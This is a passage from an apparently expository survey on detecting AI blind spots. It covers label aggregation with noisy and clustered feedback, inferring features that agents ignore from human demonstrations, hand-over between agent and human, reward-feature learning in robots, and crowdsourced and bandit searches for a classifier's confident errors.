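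A demonstrator that chooses at random among acceptable actions disagrees with the agent at least some of the time everywhere, which makes the safe observations more alike. If all three actions are acceptable, the demonstrator differs from the agent two-thirds of the time. If the agent's action is unacceptable, the demonstrator never takes it and so always differs. These rates are hard to tell apart with few labels, and imperfect demonstrations then gave lower accuracy than optimal ones. They gave higher accuracy only as the number of labels grew.

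The resulting map also ranked observations much better. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measure this by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen blind spot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe observation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The area was 0.6 with optimal demonstrations and 0.96 with imperfect ones.

Yet the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm had sorted the observations well but underestimated how many were blind spots, so the agent set its threshold too high and asked for help about half as often. More labels made this worse because the algorithm's classifications became more confident while its estimated prior stayed too low. With optimal demonstrations, the map was barely better than guessing, but it flagged so many observations that the agent usually asked for help when it mattered.

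To check this explanation, the researchers gave both agents the true prior, which no real agent would have. The agent with imperfect demonstrations then earned far more than the one with optimal demonstrations, so the problem was the threshold rather than the ranking.

One proposed approach splits the label budget between two kinds of demonstrations. Optimal demonstrations supply 33 percent of the labels, which the agent uses only to estimate the prior. Imperfect demonstrations supply the other 67 percent, from which the agent learns the map. In Catcher, this gave a much higher reward than imperfect demonstrations alone.

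The remedy works partly because one error offsets another. Optimal demonstrations led the algorithm to count many safe observations as blind spots, so the prior that the remedy takes from them errs on the side of caution. This may not happen in other tasks. A human demonstrator also can't supply optimal actions on request. Having the oracle check a small random sample of situations would estimate the prior more directly, at least where collecting the sample is safe.

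An undertrained simulator policy made the agent more cautious for a different reason. In many safe observations, the policy always took a slightly worse action than the optimal demonstrator, so it never received an "acceptable" label there. The estimated prior rose, and the agent asked for help at half of all steps. Its high reward of 53.9 is also partly due to the game, in which an undertrained agent is less likely to move directly under a bad fruit.

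Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that performance was better with an imperfect demonstrator and an undertrained policy together than with either alone. Their figures support this only for aggregation accuracy. With both, the F1 score was lower than with the imperfect demonstrator alone, and the reward was lower than with the undertrained policy alone.

### Labels that come in clusters

The Dawid-Skene algorithm treats the labels for an observation as independent given its true class. When an agent gathers feedback while driving or playing, successive labels often describe the same situation, which violates this assumption.

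Suppose that ten vans follow the car for 20 seconds each, and the car records a label every second. It then has 200 "acceptable" labels for "large white vehicle behind". If 2 percent of these vehicles were ambulances, the chance that 200 independent labels included no ambulance would be less than 2 percent. But the labels come from only ten vehicles, and the chance that ten vehicles include no ambulance is 82 percent. By treating the labels as independent, the algorithm would overestimate the strength of its evidence.

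*BayesPath* (2026), a system for analyzing pathology slides, deals with a similar problem. Its model labels each slide several times from different views, and the system raises each label's contribution to the power 1/n so that n labels together count as one. In the worked example, this correction would reduce the probability for 3 error labels out of 10 from 0.74 to 0.13. It is sensible if all ten labels describe one vehicle, but too strict if they describe ten different vehicles. An agent could instead apply the correction separately to each encounter.

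Ignoring dependence can have severe effects. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies language models that judge other systems' output and often make the same mistakes. It proves that if a method assumes the judges are independent, its error rate can stay above a fixed level however many judges it uses, even if each judge is right more often than wrong. This happens because most of the judges are sometimes wrong together, and the method treats their agreement as strong evidence.

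Their alternative adds a term for each pair of judges, so that agreement between judges who usually agree counts for less. With six language models as judges, it was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumed independence:

| Task | Weighted vote | With pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity of a comment | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Correctness of a summary | 0.61 | 0.68 |

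Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking whether judges' answers remain correlated after allowing for uncertainty about the true label. An agent could do the same with labels from one encounter. The pattern might also help identify blind spots, because an ambulance would produce error labels throughout an encounter, whereas harmless mismatches might be scattered across many encounters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' version of the algorithm discards this information because it keeps only the number of labels of each kind.

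### Common dangers and rare ones

The algorithm also assumes that error labels occur at the same rate in every blind spot. But the rate depends on what fraction of the real states that share an observation are dangerous, which can range from nearly all to almost none.

Suppose that p_B averages 0.3, but only 2 percent of the states behind one observation are dangerous. With a prior of 0.1 and no false error labels, ten "acceptable" labels should reduce the probability that this observation is a blind spot to about 8 percent. The algorithm uses the average rate and gets 0.3 percent. It is therefore most overconfident about rare dangers, which an agent is also least likely to have seen.

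Researchers on crowdsourcing have a related criticism. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) argue that the Dawid-Skene model doesn't capture how real ratings are distributed, and they add effects for individual items, such as how difficult each one is. A simpler model of this type, GLAD, gives each annotator an ability α and each item an ease β. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out its formula for the probability of a correct label:

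P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·β)).

But a difficulty setting doesn't solve the agent's problem. An easy safe observation with 2 percent harmless mismatches and a very misleading blind spot with 2 percent true errors produce the same mixture of labels, so no method that uses only the labels can tell them apart. The agent needs either labels without mismatches, so that one error is conclusive, or information beyond the labels.

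An observation's features can help set the prior probability that it is a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give every observation the same prior and use features such as vehicle size only afterwards, when they train the forest on the results. *BayesPath* gives each slide its own prior, based on a first look at the image. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* describes a similar option, which groups items by a classifier's predictions and gives each group its own share of positives. A car that did this could start with a higher prior for large vehicles than for small ones, so that a few "acceptable" labels would not rule out a blind spot for a large vehicle too quickly.

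### Inconsistent supervisors

If several people supervise an agent, a single confusion matrix hides the differences between them. Huang and colleagues estimate a separate matrix for each person who compared pairs of chatbot answers, then use the results to train language models. One of their two datasets contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. Simple averaging produced ties in 12 percent of these comparisons, while the new method produced ties in 29 percent because it left more disagreements unresolved.

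The effect on the trained models was mixed. With one common training method, a small Llama model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult questions rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2 to 77.1. The estimates were unstable for people who had labeled only a few examples. An agent would have the same trouble with a supervisor who had watched it only briefly.

A person's reliability also varies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical rater in one large dataset gave conflicting scores to more than half of their pairs of similar prompts. In another dataset, the figure was about a third. A review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also warns that using a single reliability number for each person leaves out how much people vary between contexts. Both papers concern opinions about text, where there may be no correct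 answer, so they don't show how often a driving supervisor would contradict themselves.

*Q-OIL* (2026) provides more direct evidence from robotics. It recorded when people took over from a robot during its training and found that they intervened when its progress seemed slow, and that their corrections were suboptimal. A person may therefore interrupt an acceptable action out of impatience.

False error labels are a serious problem for the version of the algorithm that assumes every error label is true. If 1 percent of the labels on safe observations are false error labels, a safe observation with 100 labels has a 63 percent chance of receiving at least one. The algorithm would then mark that observation as a certain blind spot, however many "acceptable" labels it also received.

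Setting p_S to 0.01 instead of zero would make the algorithm less sensitive to a single error label. With the prior and p_B from the worked example, one error label out of ten would give a blind-spot probability of 0.13, and two would give 0.86. But the algorithm would then usually give too little weight to a single correct report of a rare danger.

The timing of an interruption could help distinguish the two cases. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) observes that most research on corrections uses what the person did but ignores when or why they stepped in. If a supervisor interrupts after a long stretch of slow progress, the agent could give that error label less weight than one that follows a sudden change of course. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* also uses the timing and location of interruptions to work out which earlier actions a late correction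 refers to.

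## Finding which feature the agent lacks or ignores

An engineer who knows where an agent's blind spots are may still not know what to fix. If a self-driving car makes mistakes around large vehicles, it may lack a sensor, ignore something it does sense, or need more training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied this question in two papers. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, from 2019, deals with agents that can sense the important feature but learned to ignore it. The 2021 paper with the mock kitchen deals with agents and people who can't perceive the feature.

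### Two drivers with different gaps

The 2018 experiments relied on an oracle that knows the right action everywhere. The 2019 paper replaces the oracle with a human helper who also has blind spots. Its agent trains in a simulator with cars and trucks but no ambulances. The human knows what to do around ambulances but is uncomfortable near trucks, so gives demonstrations on roads without trucks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this restricted part of the real world the demo world. Real roads have both trucks and ambulances, so neither driver can handle everything alone. Ramakrishnan's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration*, attributes these gaps to selective attention, meaning that each driver uses only some of the many things they perceive.

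The system starts with the simulator policy, the states the agent visited in training, the human's demonstrations, and a list of everything the agent can sense. It gets no rewards from the demonstrations or from the real world. It can't observe how the human makes decisions, so it has to infer from the human's actions which features the human uses.

### Finding the features behind the human's actions

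The first step is to imitate the human. Ramakrishnan and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the demonstrations. This model gives each feature a weight for each action, adds up the weighted features, and converts the totals into probabilities. Features with non-zero weights form the estimate of what the human uses. (Such a selection normally needs a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero, because otherwise nearly every feature keeps a small one.)

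Some of the selected features only repeat what the agent already knows. For example, the agent may measure the distance to the car in front with a proximity sensor, while the human's actions also correlate with a camera-based car detector. If the system counted the camera detector as an ignored feature, it would treat ordinary traffic as a sign of danger. A greedy procedure therefore removes redundant features:

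1. Combine the agent's features with those the human seems to use, and measure how accurately a model predicts the human's actions from them.
2. Leave out each of the human's additional features in turn, retrain the model, and measure its accuracy again.
3. If the best of these smaller models is no worse than the original, remove that feature permanently. Choose at random if several tie.
4. Repeat until every removal lowers the accuracy.

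The additional features that remain are the ones the agent learned to ignore. In the example, the camera detector is removed because the proximity sensor makes it unnecessary, and an ambulance detector stays because nothing else explains why the human pulls over.

The procedure can remove too many features. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that it might discard features that matter only as a group, though enough features survived in their experiments. It can also discard useful backups. If every ambulance in the demonstrations has both its siren and its lights on, either feature is enough to predict the human's actions, so the procedure drops one. If it keeps only the siren, the system will miss an ambulance with its lights on but its siren off.

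Measuring how much accuracy drops when a feature is removed can also miss features that matter only for rare dangers. If ambulances appear in 1 percent of the recorded steps, removing the ambulance detector lowers accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. In a small set of demonstrations, random variation could easily hide a drop that small.

### Deciding whose error a mismatch is

Next, the system labels states as blind spots or safe, separately for the agent and the human. In simulation, Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the agent is always right, so every state is safe for it. They use the imitation model to predict what the human would do there, and mark a human blind spot if the agent's own Q-values make that action much worse:

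Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, human's predicted action) > ε.

When the human's action in a demonstration differs from what the agent would have done, either could be wrong. The system labels the mismatch as the agent's error only if one of the newly found features is active (has the value 1) in that state. Otherwise, it treats the mismatch as a random human error. For example, the agent gets the error label if the human moves aside while the ambulance detector is on and the agent would have stayed in its lane.

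| Data | Situation | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Human's predicted action is much worse | Safe | Blind spot |
| Simulation | Human's predicted action is about as good | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstrations | Same action | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstrations | Different actions, ignored feature active | Blind spot | Safe |
| Demonstrations | Different actions, no ignored feature active | Safe | Blind spot |

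The last row puts random slips in the same category as true blind spots, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues do this deliberately. Suppose the human acts at random 20 percent of the time on an empty road, where the agent is flawless. Without these labels, the system would consider both equally safe and might give control to the worse driver. (The paper's formula compares the agent's action with the one the imitation model predicts, not the one the human took. Taken literally, this would hide many random slips, because the model predicts what the human usually does.)

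The rule can still assign blame wrongly. It blames the agent for a careless swerve near an ambulance and the human for a harmless difference in style on an empty road. The labels from simulation are also less certain than they look. The imitation model has no data on the human driving near trucks, so it gives trucks no weight and predicts that the human will drive as if they weren't there. It would make the same prediction for an experienced truck driver who met no trucks during the recording.

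### How common each kind of blind spot is

There is much more simulation data than demonstration data, so pooling the two would make human blind spots seem far more common than they are. To avoid this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate three shares of the real world: α_h, where only the human has a blind spot; α_a, where only the agent does; and α_n, where neither does.

The simulator contains no agent blind spots, so its states belong to the human's share or to neither. The demo world likewise contains only the agent's share and the states that are safe for both. If x is the proportion of human blind spots in the simulation data and y the proportion of agent blind spots in the demonstrations, then

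x = α_h / (α_h + α_n)

y = α_a / (α_a + α_n)

α_h + α_a + α_n = 1.

Suppose x is 20 percent and y is 10 percent. The first equation gives α_h = 0.25·α_n, and the second gives α_a = 0.111·α_n. The three shares add up to 1, so 1.361·α_n = 1. The shares are therefore about 0.18 for the human, 0.08 for the agent and 0.73 for neither.

These equations leave out situations in which both drivers have a blind spot, such as a road with a truck and an ambulance on it. Suppose trucks are present in 20 percent of real states and ambulances in 10 percent, independently of each other. The two data sets then give exactly the proportions in the example, but the true shares are slightly different:

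| Who has a blind spot | Estimated share | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 18.4% | 18% |
| Agent only | 8.2% | 8% |
| Neither | 73.5% | 72% |
| Both | 0% | 2% |

The equations spread the missing 2 percent over the other three groups. This barely changes the estimates, but the missing situations are the most dangerous ones.

The estimates depend much more on how realistic the demonstrations are. If researchers stage ambulance encounters so that half of the demonstrated states are agent blind spots, the estimated share of agent blind spots rises from 8 to 44 percent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that each data set on its own has a realistic mix of safe states and blind spots.

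### Who takes control

The system repeats examples until the training data match the estimated shares, then trains two random forests. One predicts p_a, the risk that a state is a blind spot for the agent, and the other predicts p_h, the same risk for the human. The agent acts if p_a ≤ p_h and the human acts otherwise, which is one of many possible hand-over rules.

Near an ambulance, the risks might be 0.8 for the agent and 0.1 for the human, so the human drives. Near a truck, they might be 0.05 and 0.7, so the agent drives. With both vehicles nearby, the risks might be 0.8 and 0.7, and the human would take over because their risk is lower, though still high. The rule has no threshold above which the car slows down or stops.

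Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the approach in a version of Catcher and in a highway game, using a program trained in the demo world in place of a human. In Catcher, the agent had seen small red and blue fruit, while the simulated human had seen only blue fruit, both small and large. Large blue fruit was therefore a blind spot for the agent, and small red fruit was one for the simulated human. Large red fruit would have been new to both, but the paper doesn't list it as a blind spot for either.

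The highway game has three lanes and 106 features, including the positions of the nearest cars, trucks and ambulances. As in the driving example, the agent had never encountered ambulances and the human had never encountered trucks. The researchers varied how many of the blind spots were the agent's and compared the reward with that of an "optimal hand-over", a second learner trained in the real version of the game to choose which of the two should drive.

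In both games, using the predicted risks to decide when to hand over control earned nearly as much reward as the optimal hand-over, and much more than the agent or the human earned alone. The system gave most of the remaining control to the agent and called on the human mainly when a newly found feature was active. On the highway, even the optimal hand-over earned less as ambulances became more common, because sometimes neither driver had a safe action.

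These results depended on removing irrelevant features. Keeping Catcher's 20 texture features or the driving game's red trees made the system give the human control all the time, so it earned only the reward the human earned alone. With the irrelevant features removed and enough demonstrations, the system performed as well as the optimal hand-over.

However, the red trees were an easy distraction to remove. They were present throughout the demonstrations, so they couldn't help predict when the human would change lanes. A hospital sign would be a harder test, because ambulances often drive past it and drivers would often move aside there.

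The researchers also made the human sometimes act at random in the highway game. The system's reward fell, but less than the alternatives' did, because it learned to choose the agent where both could drive. It even did better than the optimal hand-over, which had learned to rely on a human who never made random errors.

### The Generative Error Model

The 2021 paper reverses the roles. An observer who knows every relevant feature and the best action in every situation watches somebody else, the actor, who may be a person or a trained agent. The observer wants to know which of the actor's errors come from features the actor can't perceive. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call their method the Generative Error Model because it describes how an error comes about, step by step:

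- A vector b contains a 1 for each feature hidden from the actor and a 0 for each visible one.
- The actor's observation o is the true state with the hidden features blanked out.
- The actor fills the gaps with assumptions, which gives the implicit state s.
- The actor takes the best action for s with probability 1 − η and a random action with probability η, the execution noise.
- The acceptable function determines whether that action was an error in the true state.

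For example, an actor that can't tell red objects from green ones might assume that every object is green. Apart from some random actions, its behavior would then be sensible for green objects.

Inference runs through these steps in reverse, from the recorded actions to b and η. By Bayes' rule, for a data set D of states and actions,

P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) · P(η) · ∏ᵢ Σₛ P(s | oᵢ) · π*(aᵢ | s, η),

where π* is the best policy with noise η added. The formula multiplies over all recorded actions and, for each one, sums over everything the actor might have assumed. It doesn't contain the error labels, since the observer can already work them out from the true state and the action.

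Suppose the actor has four possible moves and walks towards a red object it should avoid. If it can see color and its noise is 10 percent, the probability of this move is 0.1/4, or 2.5 percent. If it is color-blind and takes every object for green, the probability is 92.5 percent. One such move therefore multiplies the odds of color blindness over normal sight by 37. With 40 percent noise, it multiplies them by only 7.

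The researchers calculate the formula exactly in small problems and use collapsed Gibbs sampling in larger ones. The sampler alternates between drawing b given the current η and drawing η given the current b, and the frequency of each value approximates its probability. It sums over o and s instead of drawing them, because they depend so closely on b that drawing them would keep the sampler near its starting point.

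### What the model recovered

In the first test, a trained agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a 10-by-10 grid. It couldn't see color, assumed that everything was green, and acted at random 10 percent of the time. After 100 recorded actions, the model assigned a 70 percent probability to the correct answer, that color was the only feature hidden from the agent. However, its most likely value for how often the agent acted at random was 40 percent instead of 10 percent.

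Including the noise still helped. When the agent acted at random 30 percent of the time, a version of the model with the noise fixed at 1 percent could account for the random moves only by adding hidden features. The full model estimated the noise poorly but still recovered the right answer.

The mock kitchen, where people cooked from memory and couldn't tell salt from sugar, was a harder test. The model allowed for hidden contents in up to three of the kitchen's 14 locations, which gives 470 possible answers. When run separately on each participant's data, it identified exactly the salt and sugar locations about 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for a random guess.

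The model did very badly with the noise fixed at 1 percent, but at 20 percent, close to the true level, it did about as well as when it estimated the noise itself. It also identified sugar as the ingredient people most probably thought was in the salt's place.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues list systematic policy errors as one kind of error that hidden features don't cause, but their model has no variable for them. Random noise has to account for carelessness, lack of practice and wrong beliefs about the task. A cook who misremembers a recipe and always adds the same wrong ingredient doesn't behave randomly, so the model could wrongly attribute the habit to a hidden feature. They suggest adding separate causes to the model, though more causes would be harder to tell apart. Even with only hidden features and noise, a hidden feature with little noise may fit the data about as well as no hidden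 feature with a lot of noise.

### Why the cause matters

A driver who misses cars outside their field of view needs a warning light, but one who sees the cars and reacts too slowly needs practice. A diagnosis also shows which remedy to try first. In the kitchen, salt and sugar mix-ups made up less than a third of the errors, so better training could have prevented more errors than labels could, even though the researchers had designed the kitchen to contain a blind spot. They propose extending the model to estimate how much each remedy would help before anyone adopts it.

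Both papers' methods can identify the responsible feature only if it is on a predefined list. The 2019 system can select only features the agent senses, and the 2021 observer must know the complete state.

### Noticing that no listed feature fits

A robot can sometimes detect that its list of features is incomplete. In reward learning, a robot infers what a person wants by giving each feature a weight. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup. Its reward model uses three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. If a person guides the cup away from their own body, no combination of the three explains the movement well. An ordinary method would still pick the combination that fits best and learn a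 preference the person doesn't have.

Their robot also estimates its confidence, β, that its features can explain the person's input. If θ is a set of weights and Φ the features added up over a movement, the probability of that movement is

P(movement | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · θ·Φ(movement)).

With a high β, the person nearly always chooses movements that score well under the weights θ. With β at zero, they move at random. The robot updates its beliefs about θ and β together. After an imperfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, it found the right weights with fairly high confidence. But after a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person, its belief was spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

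For physical corrections, the robot uses a faster estimate. It compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The difference between the two squared forces is the unexplained effort, and the robot's confidence is inversely proportional to it. Suppose someone pushes the arm down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 4. Only the downward part brings the cup closer to the table, so the unexplained effort is 25 − 9 = 16. If the sideways force is 1 instead, the unexplained effort is 10 − 9 = 1, and the robot's confidence is 16 times higher.

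When its confidence is low, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the push. This reduces false learning, but it doesn't show the robot which feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues also warn that the robot may mistake a missing feature for noise, a difficulty shared by the Generative Error Model. A longer list of features makes this more likely, because some combination of them will roughly explain almost any single correction. The robot may need many different corrections before none of its explanations fits them all.

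### Teaching the robot a new feature

Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, a person can teach it that feature directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) introduces the feature trace, a movement that starts where the feature is strong and ends where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person puts the robot's hand above the laptop and guides it away, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

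A neural network φ learns to assign each state a value between 0 and 1. The person gives no numbers, only the order of the states. The training method treats each pair of states in a trace as a comparison, with the probability that s has more of the feature than s′ given by

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Training favors feature values that are higher for earlier states in a trace than for later ones, and that are equal across the starting points of different traces and across their end points. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces yield more than 7,000 comparisons. The robot then adds the feature to its list and uses the original correction to learn how much weight to give it.

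Bobu and colleagues compared learning a reward using traces with learning it from complete demonstrations of the task. They tested a robot arm on three tasks, each with one feature missing from the robot's list. The reward learned using traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more states.

Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, also taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to expert-taught features than to untrained ones. Rewards built on them were more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But the researchers told the participants which features to teach, so they didn't have to discover anything themselves. Somebody who corrects a robot because its movements feel uncomfortable may not know how to turn that feeling into a trace.

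In later work, people taught every feature separately, starting from an empty list. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) found that this usually worked better than learning from demonstrations alone, though the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

Feature traces work only if the robot's sensor data contain the feature in some form. The arm received the positions of its joints and of nearby objects as input, so it could calculate its distance from the laptop once it had learned that this distance mattered. A car with no sensor that distinguishes an ambulance from a van would record the same data at both ends of a trace.

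### When the teacher neglects a feature

Methods that infer features from human behavior depend on the person paying attention to what matters. *CIVIL* (2025), a method for teaching robot arms from images, assumes that people know the relevant features and act only on them. For example, a person reaching for a cup ignores the position of a bowl. *TransMASK* (2026) learns a compressed description of the state that keeps what the expert's actions depend on and discards everything else, including clutter that might happen to correlate with those actions.

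A method that selects features from a person's demonstrations may discard an important feature if the person neglects it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone showing a robot how to carry coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and its distance from a laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to control the distance. The paper models each feature's influence on a demonstration as its importance multiplied by the person's attention to it, so the demonstrations look the same whether the importance or the attention is zero.

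The robot measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. People keep a feature fairly constant if they attend to it, so high variation suggests they are ignoring it. Because some features naturally vary more than others, the researchers simulate how much each one varies when a policy optimizes it and when it doesn't. A language model filters out features unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about, for instance with "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations.

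Merker and colleagues tested these explanations with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot had named the neglected feature, new demonstrations raised the quality of the learned behavior by 0.021 on average, on a scale normalized by the range of possible rewards. Quality fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed what it had learned so far. The improvement is small but statistically significant. The researchers ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so the study tests only the explanation, not the method for detecting neglect.

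New demonstrations require more work from a person who has already had trouble with the feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two movements and asks which is better. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and makes no initial assumption about the weights of neglected ones. The most informative questions then compare movements that differ in a neglected feature. In simulation, when the robot could ask only a few questions, this method did up to 30.8 percent better than the standard way of choosing them. In a user study, both the improved starting assumptions and an explanation of what to look at improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

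Both methods need a list of candidate features that includes the neglected one. If distance from people is not on the list, the robot can't ask about it until somebody adds it, for example with feature traces.

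## Finding confident errors in classifiers and in agents that act in sequence

Demonstrations and corrections reveal errors only in situations that come up while somebody is driving or supervising. Choosing situations deliberately may reveal more errors when an oracle has time for only a few hundred questions. Most research on how to choose them concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to a category such as "cat" or "dog". Researchers call a classifier's low-confidence errors known unknowns and its high-confidence errors unknown unknowns.

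### Why asking about uncertain cases misses confident errors

Active learning is a common way to reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. The classifier picks the inputs it is least certain about, a person labels them, and the classifier retrains on those labels. This works well for inputs near the boundary between two categories, but it tends not to pick inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

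*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier trained on images in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Color separates the two perfectly, so the classifier may learn to rely on it and ignore whiskers and nose shape. It then classifies a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Active learning would put that image near the end of the labeling queue because it prioritizes images the classifier is uncertain about.

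Random checks can find such errors, but slowly. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost) describes a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the filter correctly classifies 95 percent of the pages with hate speech and 95 percent of those without. A random sample of 20,000 pages then contains 20 with hate speech, of which the filter misses one. Checkers looking for that page also have to go through about 1,000 harmless pages that the filter flagged by mistake.

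A single confident error is weak evidence of a blind spot, however, because even a well-calibrated classifier is wrong in about one of every 20 predictions it makes with 95 percent confidence. The errors worth finding occur more often than the classifier's confidence implies, and they tend to come in groups, like the white dogs.

### Paying people to find failures

Attenberg and colleagues turned the search for errors into a game. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit web addresses that a classifier would get wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each one that trusted judges confirmed the classifier had misclassified.

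The first version failed because workers waited minutes or hours for a verdict and couldn't tell how well they were doing. The researchers then displayed the classifier's answer immediately, but workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged as hate speech, since these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random web addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each type of error, and the bonus grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

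The researchers compared the game with a random sample drawn equally from each band of confidence. For hate speech, 27 percent of the workers' submissions exposed an error, compared with 9 percent of the sample. For adult content, the figures were just over 25 percent and 16 percent. In about a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100 percent confident that the page was harmless, whereas most errors in the sample were near misses. These percentages don't measure how often the classifier fails in normal use, because the workers were looking for failures.

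The errors the workers found also had something in common, since a new model trained on some of them could classify the others fairly well. The model did poorly on errors from the random sample, so the two methods were finding different problems.

Workers in this game had to guess where the classifier was weak. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers a starting point by learning simple decision rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions, then presenting a rule to them as a challenge. Given a rule such as "white animals are cats", a worker would quickly think of a white dog.

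### Grouping confident predictions

Lakkaraju and colleagues automate the choice of questions. Their method needs only the classifier's predictions and confidence scores, not its training data or inner workings. The tester picks a critical class, one where a false positive is harmful, and collects all inputs that the classifier assigns to it with confidence above a threshold. An oracle can reveal the true label of a limited number of these inputs.

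The method first divides the inputs into groups with short descriptions, such as "white and indoors". A good group contains inputs with similar features and similar confidence scores. Each candidate description q has a weight:

g(q) = λ₁·g₁(q) − λ₂·g₂(q) + λ₃·g₃(q) − λ₄·g₄(q) + λ₅·g₅(q).

Here g₁ is the sum of the distances between the group's members and their average features, and g₂ is the sum of their distances from the averages of the other candidate groups. The terms g₃ and g₄ do the same for confidence scores, g₅ is the number of conditions in the description, and the λs set each term's importance. The objective is to choose descriptions with the lowest total weight such that every input matches at least one.

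Finding the best choice is NP-hard, so the method repeatedly picks the description that covers the most new inputs per unit of weight. Suppose a classifier confidently calls ten animals cats, and the candidates are these:

| Description | Images covered | Weight | Images per unit of weight | After choosing "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Brown | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | – |
| Indoors | 3 white, 2 brown | 3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

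"Brown" comes first. The two brown animals indoors no longer count as new, so the value of "indoors" falls and "white" comes next, which covers everything. For N inputs, the total weight is at most about ln N times the lowest possible. (This guarantee requires positive weights, so the subtracted terms must not outweigh the others.)

### Choosing which group to query

Some groups contain many more errors than others, but the tester doesn't know which. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each group corresponds to a machine, and each query draws a random input from one group. A query that reveals an error earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty for the oracle's time.

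After one query in every group, the method always picks the group with the highest score:

score of group i = ū(i) + √(2·ln N / N(i)).

The first term, ū(i), is the average reward from the group so far. The second is a bonus for groups with few queries, where N(i) is the group's number of queries and N the total for all groups. Both terms give older queries less weight, because removing errors from a group changes how many remain:

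weight of a past query = inputs left in the group now / inputs left just after that query.

Suppose group A has 10 images and group B has 100, and queries cost nothing. The first query finds an error in A, and the second finds none in B. The rule then picks A three times in a row and finds an error, no error and another error. The weights of A's four queries are now 6/9, 6/8, 6/7 and 1, which gives these scores:

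| | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.68 |
| Group B | 0 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

The rule queries B next, although the classifier got three of A's four images wrong, because one image is weak evidence about a group of 100. If the classifier also gets the second image from B right, B's score falls to 1.29 and the rule returns to A, which now scores 1.75.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

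- 10,000 sentences from film reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative
- 10,000 sentences that are either subjective or objective
- 50,000 Amazon reviews, with training on electronics and testing on books
- 25,000 images of cats and dogs, with only black dogs and no black cats in training

For the first two, they created blind spots by removing some kinds of sentences from the training data. The budget was 20 percent of the confident predictions.

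The grouping concentrated the errors. Entropy, which is highest when errors are spread evenly over the groups, was 32 to 37 percent lower than with random groups of the same sizes. With these groups, the bandit rule lost less potential reward than every alternative on three datasets, but one alternative did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. The full method also beat choosing inputs at random, choosing those with the least confident predictions, and choosing those least similar to the training data. In the image test, it often queried groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs but soon queried white cats less often, which the classifier had seen in training.

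The confidence threshold in these tests was only 0.65. A well-calibrated classifier is wrong about a third of the time just above that level, so some of the rewarded errors were expected at that confidence.

Like the blind-spot map for agents, the method works only if the errors correlate with features in the data. The white dogs meet this condition because their whiskers and nose shape were in the data, although the classifier ignored them. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without such features, the search would do no better than chance.

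### Rewarding coverage as well as the number of errors

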